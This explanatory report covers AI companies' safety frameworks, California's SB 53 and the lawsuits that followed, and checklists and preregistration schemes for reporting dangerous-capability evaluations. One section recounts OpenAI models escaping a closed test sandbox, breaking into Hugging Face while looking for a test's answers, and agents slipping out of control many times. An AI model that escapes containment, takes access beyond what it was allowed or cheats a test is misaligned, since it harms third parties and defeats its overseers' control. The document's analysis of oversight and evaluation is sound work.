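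Several outsiders thought there was no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She also found parts of OpenAI's report on the model hard to reconcile. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but much later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

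SB 53 gives courts a little help with such a dispute. Under its final provisions, courts should interpret the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which may count against a very narrow reading of a company's duties. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements but doesn't mention failures to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might not excuse a breach. But the law has no rule for choosing between two readings of a framework, and no official has to settle the question before the company releases the model.

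Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have formally amended the framework and published its reasons.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No court has ruled on which reading was right.

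### Were the models that hacked Hugging Face "Critical"?

In July 2026, the same question came up about a higher threshold. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models had been taking a test of hacking skill and were looking for its answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to get an accurate measurement.

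A Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached this level. Johnston said that "a plain reading" of the definition supported this view, because the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried several lines of attack and combined previously unknown flaws.

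Johnston also saw how OpenAI could argue the opposite. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. OpenAI could argue that the attack may not have involved the most severe kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system, and that one or two victims are not obviously "many".

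The definition's alternative criterion, a new kind of attack planned from only a general goal, fits the incident better, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But people could still argue about how new the methods were and how well defended the target was. OpenAI published the definition more than a year before the incident, but it still leaves a lot to be decided afterward.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra but said Astra had not been involved in the hack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement therefore didn't settle how OpenAI should have rated the models that were involved.

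The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Even on OpenAI's reading, the framework seems to call for safeguards against misalignment when both are true. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. If the proxy tests had not revealed this much autonomy beforehand, as OpenAI might reply, they were a poor basis for deciding that safeguards weren't needed.

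It isn't clear which of OpenAI's documents is legally binding. In February, Nolan said that SB 53 now required OpenAI to keep the commitments in its Preparedness Framework. In July, she called the framework a voluntary commitment "rather than a legal requirement". SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own published framework, so her July description is right only if a different document serves as OpenAI's framework under the law. OpenAI could argue that this document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with its legal duties in mind.

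Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. There are good reasons to rewrite a plan that dates largely from 2023, but anyone judging how OpenAI handled the July models will need the old version.

### What the state has done

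California's reporting rules did not clearly cover the hack. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition applies only to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

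KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The state would still have had to show both deception of OpenAI and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The company proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would help with attacks like the one in July, but it wouldn't require companies to publish test results for models they never release, such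 as GPT-6.1 Astra.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The lawsuit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is under public nuisance law. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the same two laws. Neither claim is under SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support the first one, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful"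 practice.

Much of the state's case nevertheless concerns promises. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct. The older laws probably suit this case better because they let the state seek court orders and the return of profits as well as fines. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Unfair Competition Law's fine is only $2,500, but the state is seeking that amount from each defendant for each violation it proves.

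The complaint also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an investigator with legal powers could see only the cases that OpenAI chose to describe.

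OpenAI disputes the state's account. It told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It also told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

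Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a separate suit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They too had to rely on the older law, because private groups can't sue under SB 53.

### Do legal duties make plans vaguer?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework is much thinner. It defines levels of risk but doesn't tie them to safeguards that Anthropic must adopt. Two months later, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it therefore changed only the voluntary policy.

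Gallagher objects that the detailed promises now have no legal force, while the binding ones are vague. She adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow. She finds the arrangement more disappointing because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

The incentive she describes is real, because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for how precise those promises must be. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that scores above 50 on a certain test, and another promises to consider all available evidence. If both release a model that scores 60, the first has broken its framework and can be fined. The second probably hasn't broken its framework, though its model is no safer.

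Still, keeping two documents has a benefit. If every ambitious goal became enforceable, a careful company's lawyers would remove the goals it wasn't sure of meeting, and the public would know less about what the company was trying to do. The law may also still apply to the voluntary policy, because a false claim by Anthropic to be following it could count as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

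The evidence that the law has made plans vaguer is mixed. xAI republished its 50% limit on dishonesty two days before SB 53 took effect, though it had good reason to remove the limit then if it was worried about fines. It removed the limit six months later, which would fit the theory, but it was also changing its tests. SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for any material change, and removing the only numerical limits in a framework seems material. Unless xAI explained the change elsewhere, it doesn't seem to have published a justification.

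The plans were also vague before they had any legal force. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the AI abilities that would make them pause development.

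The study graded what companies wrote, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company does a third of what is needed to be safe. The company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. The criteria also come from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have much better data on how often things fail. A more useful figure is 52%, the score a company could get by adopting the best existing practice from each of the twelve frameworks. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of the gap between the typical framework and that score, because another company had already written down each missing practice.

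### The case for leaving the details to companies

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has advised the White House, thinks SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball believes that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should lead.

The record of AI testing strongly supports this argument. In May 2025, Anthropic said its data-file test was useless for ruling out danger because Claude Opus 4 had passed it. If legislators had required that test by law that spring, companies might still be running it to comply, even though a safe score would provide no information. A detailed law can also discourage companies from developing better tests, since they get no credit for using them.

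Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think companies should either. She points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid fixing a test in law for years. But it would take time to build, and AI safety testing is a much less settled subject than accounting was. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

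Ball's argument is stronger against a law that chooses the tests than against one that requires companies to write down their own choices. Legislators could let OpenAI decide how to measure long-range autonomy and what score would matter, but require it to file both decisions with the state before it tests the next model, much as researchers register a trial.

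## Scoring published reports against a checklist

The new laws in California and New York require companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments but let them decide how much detail to include. Several groups of researchers have written checklists of what a good report would contain and used them to score published reports. STREAM, the 2025 standard from McCaslin and colleagues, covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks.

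### How STREAM works

McCaslin and colleagues started from an earlier checklist by team member Luca Righetti. Three members expanded it separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to score two recent reports, so that the team could reword any criteria the scorers had interpreted differently.

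The published version has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, with a margin of error |
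| Baseline | 5 | Human experts' scores, or a reason for not having any |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

At most 23 criteria apply to any single test because some criteria are alternatives. For example, a test with human graders has different requirements from one with automated graders.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A report that doesn't meet the minimum earns no points. A report that meets it "partially satisfies" the criterion and earns half a point. If the report also gives all or most of the information required for full credit, it "satisfies" the criterion and earns one point.

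Suppose a model scores 54% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A company that publishes only that number gets no points on the criterion about what the score means. It gets half a point if it adds that a low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. For the full point, it should also say what counts as a low score (perhaps anything below 60%, the average for science students), explain why, and say whether it chose that threshold before or after running the test.

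Only information in the report itself counts. If the experts' scores appear in the benchmark's original paper but not in the system card, the company gets no credit for them. This rule is strict, but it means readers can find all the evidence in one place. A company can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them.

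McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. This rule is sensible because all the criteria carry equal weight, so a report could satisfy 22 out of 23 without stating what would have changed the company's conclusion.

### What would have changed the company's mind

Two of the criteria come close to requiring prespecification. One, used in the troubleshooting example, covers which results would rule a capability in or out. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, a fictional company has preregistered that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. The questions are multiple-choice and probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than a novice on them is unlikely to be dangerous. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence of danger, and the company would have to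 do more tests.

The other criterion concerns the overall conclusion. To meet the minimum, a company must say what results or other evidence could have led it to a different conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample answer, the fictional company sends its rule to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of these are true:

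- The model beats the average expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers, who try to get around its safeguards, succeed at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of a panel of experts think the model needs stronger safeguards.

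An outsider with the results could apply this rule and check the company's rating. The company could still change its interpretation later, but it would have to disclose the change.

However, to meet either criterion, a company only has to say *whether* it planned in advance. A company that writes "we chose this threshold after seeing the score" can get full credit. On the first criterion, it might even get full credit without mentioning the timing, because a report needs only "all or most" of the information. STREAM is meant to judge the reporting and not the tests, so a high score isn't evidence that a company fixed its thresholds in advance.

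### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers helped write STREAM, which came out after the companies released these reports.

For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first scoring of the Gemini report. The researchers sent their scores to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

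| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Biology research questions (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

These counts are generous, because a criterion that a report only partially satisfied counts the same as one it satisfied.

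Each company left out details that another had reported, so a company could improve its reports considerably by including what its competitors already report. For their versions of the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but not the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues took the best reporting from any of the three companies and found that it satisfied eight of 23 criteria and partially satisfied another eight.

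None of the reports even partially met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in detail, and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

Sample questions are most useful when a test is private. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions test simple facts or reasoning and planning. Companies may worry about publishing something dangerous, but OpenAI had already published an example in 2024 with the sensitive parts removed.

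The Opus 4 report failed on falsification because Anthropic didn't say which combination of results would change its overall conclusion. Anthropic printed thresholds next to its results, but they applied to individual tests. When the bioweapons trial and one of the virology tasks supported different conclusions, readers could not have worked out from the thresholds alone that Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards.

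Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that, before testing, a company publish examples of results that would signal a much higher risk than it expects, without promising to be bound by them. Readers could then see when a company had departed from its own expectations and ask why.

These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so a typical report would probably have scored lower. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1. The scores also cover only benchmarks. For Opus 4, that excludes the trial of bioweapons planning, which was arguably the most informative test in the report.

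The results are from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting seemed to be getting more detailed over time. They asked others to score newer reports, but nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for any from 2026, so it is unclear whether companies now do better on the seven criteria that all three reports missed.

Clear interpretation has become more important since then because models now exceed the human baselines by a wider margin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on the virology test and experts about 22%. Its summary of later system cards describes the case for ruling out a higher biological threshold as "less clear" for at least two models. When a model scores more than twice as high as the experts, readers depend on the company to explain what score it would have considered concerning.

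### How one test gave two pictures of o3

The virology test measures whether a model can find what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. For the o3 report, OpenAI used questions with a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which the model must identify all the correct answers to each question. In this format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

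A harder format can reveal a difference like this because small errors compound. Suppose each question contains five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that is right about 81% of the statements gets the whole question right only 35% of the time (0.81⁵), while a model that is right about 85% does so 44% of the time. Reed and colleagues also suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. That ceiling can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes.

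OpenAI didn't break any rule here. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out. The format may not explain the whole change in scores, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and a different organisation ran the later test.

The single-answer score could also make o3 look too strong. The experts' average of about 22% comes from the harder format, so a reader who compares it with 59% would think o3 did almost three times as well as the experts. In the harder format, o3 did twice as well. Reed and colleagues had the same problem when they added experts' scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, but the researchers noted that their virology baseline came from the harder format.

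The format of the questions is therefore part of an outcome's definition, just as the number of attempts is. OpenAI handled this better for another test in the same report, on laboratory protocols, by explaining that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

### Who tested the model, and on what terms

STREAM includes little about the people who run the tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist that covers them and uses it to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some from AI companies and others from outside testers. Each report is scored from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine items.

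The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest for describing their limitations (1.30) and what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They scored much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the testers were selected and paid. Only three reports contained anything on integrity, and these mostly described people hired for human comparisons, not the testers.

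Readers need this information to interpret a reassuring result. "We found no dangerous abilities" means much less if the testers had three days and a version of the model that refused most questions. Some testers now promise to disclose such details. SecureBio, for example, says its public reports state which model versions it had access to and whether the developer paid for the work.

None of the 20 reports gave obsolescence criteria, which list the changes to a model, such as heavy fine-tuning, after which the results would no longer apply. Such criteria would have helped readers judge whether GPT-5.2 Pro and the updated Deep Think needed their own tests.

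Twenty reports is a small sample, and a three-point scale leaves out a lot of detail. Reporting also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so a single report isn't a reliable guide to how a company usually reports its tests.

### Counting missing details automatically

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automated the process and applied it on a much larger scale. (It is separate from *EvalCards*, a template proposed by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues in 2025.) The software collects results from existing databases and leaderboards, matches different names for the same model or test, and flags missing details. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Most of these are unrelated to weapons.

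At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. Their field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

The 96.5% figure may reflect the databases as much as the tests. The software can find a plan only if someone has recorded a link to it, and the databases it draws on may not have a field for one. Similarly, a setting described in a company's system card would probably count as missing if nobody entered it in a database. The figure therefore shows how hard it is to find the details, and may overstate how often companies fail to publish them anywhere.

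The project's findings on independent checks may be more useful. Most published scores had no second result to compare them with, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only the developer or only outsiders had reported a result. In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported a result on the same metric, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, and the researchers didn't allow for random variation.

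### When the results don't support the conclusion

Better documentation doesn't help if the company draws the wrong conclusion from its results. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that this was the main problem with the reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models seemed to do well on many of the tests, but the companies still concluded that the models weren't dangerous, and usually didn't explain why.

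In the o3 report, for example, OpenAI gave results from four biology tests. It described one test as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without saying which results would have shown that they could. In cybersecurity, it reported that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to count as dangerous. But Deep Research had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have counted as dangerous.

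Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made many scores too low. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an older Claude model, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on a research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that it was safe.

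He says he chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is. A commenter on the post gave a reasonable defence of the companies' conclusions, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so models do better on them than they would in real use. On that view, a company can set its thresholds high and treat a strong score as only weak evidence of danger. This may well be true, since answering questions about virology is very different from helping a novice grow a virus. If so, the company should explain this in its report and describe a result that would be strong evidence of danger.

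Stein-Perlman's demands overlap with STREAM more than his title suggests. He wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and STREAM's two criteria on planning require the same. A company could satisfy both and still reason badly, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. But readers would find it much easier to see where the reasoning went wrong. For example, once Reed and colleagues had put the experts' scores next to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, Google's claim that the model lacked dangerous biological abilities was harder to accept without further explanation.

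Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered and doubted that test results had much influence on what companies released or which safeguards they used. One counterexample is Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter safeguards partly because of its test results. But if Stein-Perlman is right about most releases, a better report would inform the public without making the model any safer.

### Tests that never reach the page

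A checklist score covers only what a company has published. Suppose one company runs ten tests, publishes only the six with reassuring results, and meets every checklist criterion for each. Another runs ten tests and publishes them all, but meets only half the criteria for each. The first would score 100% and the second 50%, even though only the second reported its bad results.

STREAM reduces this problem slightly. One criterion asks companies to report results under different test conditions, or to state that they didn't try any, partly to discourage them from picking the most convenient condition. In another sample answer, the fictional company discloses that it assessed twelve threat scenarios whose details it can't publish safely. Such statements are useful even if outsiders can't check them immediately. Although a company says nothing false by leaving out a test, an employee or a regulator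 can expose the lie if it falsely claims to have run no others.

Scoring one report at a time also misses changes between reports. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called a set of biology research questions saturated and said it no longer considered them valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that in the Claude 4 report, Anthropic used the questions again and said its models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier statement. Someone scoring the later report alone would see a test, a threshold and a result, and would have no reason to deduct points.

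CONSORT has the same limits, which is why the COMPare team checked each paper against an earlier plan. An AI checklist could ask companies to list every test they ran and explain why they left any out of the report. To verify that list, readers would need a plan the company had filed before testing, or confirmation from someone who had seen the unpublished results.

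## Preregistering AI evaluations: proposals and trials

Researchers have written templates for filing an AI test plan in advance, and one team has used the methods of a registered clinical trial to measure how much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory.

### How PREP-Eval works

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases in their PREP-Eval protocol. A team completes the first three before it collects any data:

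1. **Goals.** The team writes down why it is running the evaluation, what it will test and what would make the evaluation a success.
2. **Design.** It surveys the available methods, justifies its choice and specifies how it will analyse the data.
3. **Plan.** It sets a timetable and budget, asks for comments and deposits the plan in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It runs a pilot, documents any changes that the pilot makes necessary, and then runs the full test.
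5. **Analysis.** It carries out the planned analysis and looks into anything unexpected.
6. **Review.** It files a final report alongside the plan and explains each deviation.

A team can go back a phase. For example, if it finds no suitable benchmark in phase 2, it may have to change its goals. The registered plan stays on file, so readers can see how far the final evaluation differs from it. The team can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or a trusted outsider.

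In one of the six worked examples, a team has to choose between two face-recognition systems. Its entry would include:

| Part of the entry | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Success | Finding out whether the new system is significantly better, significantly worse or no different |
| Measures | Sensitivity (how often it accepts a true match), specificity (how often it rejects a false one) and three measures of overall accuracy |
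| Groups | Race, gender and age |
| Conditions | Differences in lighting, movement and other surroundings |

Suppose the team compares the systems on all five measures, for ten groups of people, under four conditions, for a total of 200 comparisons. If the systems are equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will show a significant difference, and about five of those will favour the new system. With the full list on file, nobody can present those five as the whole evaluation. The team would still need to say which comparison matters most, as researchers do when they name a trial's primary outcome.

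PREP-Eval would also help with Carro and colleagues' complaint that system cards don't say whether the company tested the model on other benchmarks. They add that developers mostly justify the benchmarks they report by saying that those benchmarks are popular. A company that followed phase 2 would have to explain its choice of benchmarks before it knew the scores.

The protocol has had little practical testing, though. Five of the six examples apply it to studies that other researchers had already finished, and the sixth, on face recognition, is hypothetical. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they doubt that it covers everything a large company does to test a frontier model. The protocol also needs someone to run a registry for AI evaluations, which they leave for later.

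### Why cheap tests make selection easier

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, makes the case for registration in a neighbouring field. She writes about experiments in which AI models take the place of human subjects, for example by playing economic games or answering moral dilemmas. The researcher has to choose:

- which models to test, and which version of each
- the exact wording of the prompt
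- settings such as temperature and the amount of computation
- what to do when a model refuses or gives a garbled answer
- how to score and analyse the answers
- whether to redesign the experiment after seeing the results

Psychologists have similar freedom, but recruiting and paying people limits how many versions of an experiment they can run. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave researchers fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave many choices open. Twelve prompts, three models, four temperatures, three ways of handling refusals and three outcome measures make 1,296 versions. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, a researcher could run them all in about 11 hours for about $1,300 and publish only one.

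Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and call the finding robust. Some of this variation is probably real, since different models may behave differently and a more extreme number may have a different effect. The simulation shows how much researchers could change the result by choosing which versions to report, but it doesn't measure how often they do this.

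Dangerous-capability tests seem closer to these experiments than to ordinary benchmarks, because the questions are often private and the company chooses the prompts, tools and number of attempts. The main difference is that the company usually hopes for a low score.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the exact prompts, model versions and settings, and the rule for interpreting the result. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. If they plan to check a finding on six models, they name all six and report all six results.

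Some economists have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar, because committing to a plan is worthwhile only when experiments are expensive. Vaccaro replies that researchers should register cheap experiments precisely because cost no longer limits how many versions they can try. Publishing the code is not a substitute for registration, though many think it is, because rerunning the code reproduces only the version that the researcher chose to publish. Outsiders also can't rerun a private weapons test on an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

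### A registered trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models, and closely followed the rules of a clinical trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

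Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before the participants started. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before they learned who had been in which group. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

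| Result | With AI | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Primary outcome |
| Grew cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary outcome, not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Planned supporting analysis, significant (p = 0.025) |
| Time taken to grow cells | About six days less | | Planned exploratory analysis, significant (p = 0.02) |
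| Success on a typical task | 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62) | | Added afterwards |

AI therefore made no significant difference to the main outcome. The researchers later added another analysis, in which they broke the tasks into smaller steps and found that people with AI tended to get further, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

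Without the labels in the last column, a company could quote the first row to reassure people, and a campaigner could quote the third. Both results are real, but the trial was designed to answer the question in the first row. The labels also show that there were four secondary outcomes, so readers can allow for chance. If AI had no effect and the four outcomes were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result among them.

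The researchers also declared their changes:

| Change | When they made it |
|---|---|
| Let people move on from the first task with a less accurate result | Day 2 |
| Cut the amount of DNA required from 5 micrograms to 1 | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| Cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original | After the study, before unblinding |
| Switched to a statistical test suited to small numbers | Before unblinding |

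The third change is the most serious because it affected part of the primary outcome, producing a virus, and was made after the participants had finished. The researchers said they had supplied too little DNA for anyone to reach the original amount easily, so they reset the requirement to what their own staff could achieve. They didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't easily pick a number that favoured one group. The COMPare team would have accepted this as a declared change.

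The trial was preregistered but inconclusive. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Because the researchers had written down their expectations, readers can see how far off those were. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion study also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

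The plan also didn't set a limit on how much help would be dangerous. The researchers registered a test of whether AI helps, and failing to find a significant benefit doesn't show that the benefit is small. On the primary outcome, the AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the control group, but the plausible range ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times. This result would just pass with a limit of 2.8 times, the figure Anthropic used for its own trial of bioweapons planning, but would fail with a limit of 2. A company that picked the limit after seeing the range could therefore decide whether the result passed.

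### How a system card test compares

The closest counterpart in a system card is the same Anthropic trial, in the Claude Opus 4 card. It is better documented than most tests in such cards.

| | Laboratory trial | Anthropic's planning trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | Groups of 8 to 10 |
| Length | Eight weeks | Up to two days |
| Task | Work at the bench | A written plan |
| When the researchers fixed the main measure | Before the start, on a public registry | The card doesn't say |
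| Limit for acceptable risk | None | A gain of 2.8 times |
| Changes to the plan | Listed, with reasons | Outsiders have no earlier plan to compare |
| Publication | Six months after the trial ended | With the model |

A good safety test would have both the dated outcome of the laboratory trial and the stated limit of Anthropic's.

Anthropic corrects its cards openly. The change log for the Opus 4 card records that in September 2025 the company replaced wrong figures for a coding test with the correct ones, which it had already published in an addendum for a later model. But the log starts on the day of publication, so it doesn't cover changes made between planning the tests and publishing the results, which is the period a registry covers.

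### Objections to registering AI tests

One practical worry is that preregistration takes too long. Companies release models every few weeks, and some outside testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. Carro and colleagues themselves advise against PREP-Eval when time is very short. The laboratory trial took long enough that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during it, and the researchers gave these to participants as they came out.

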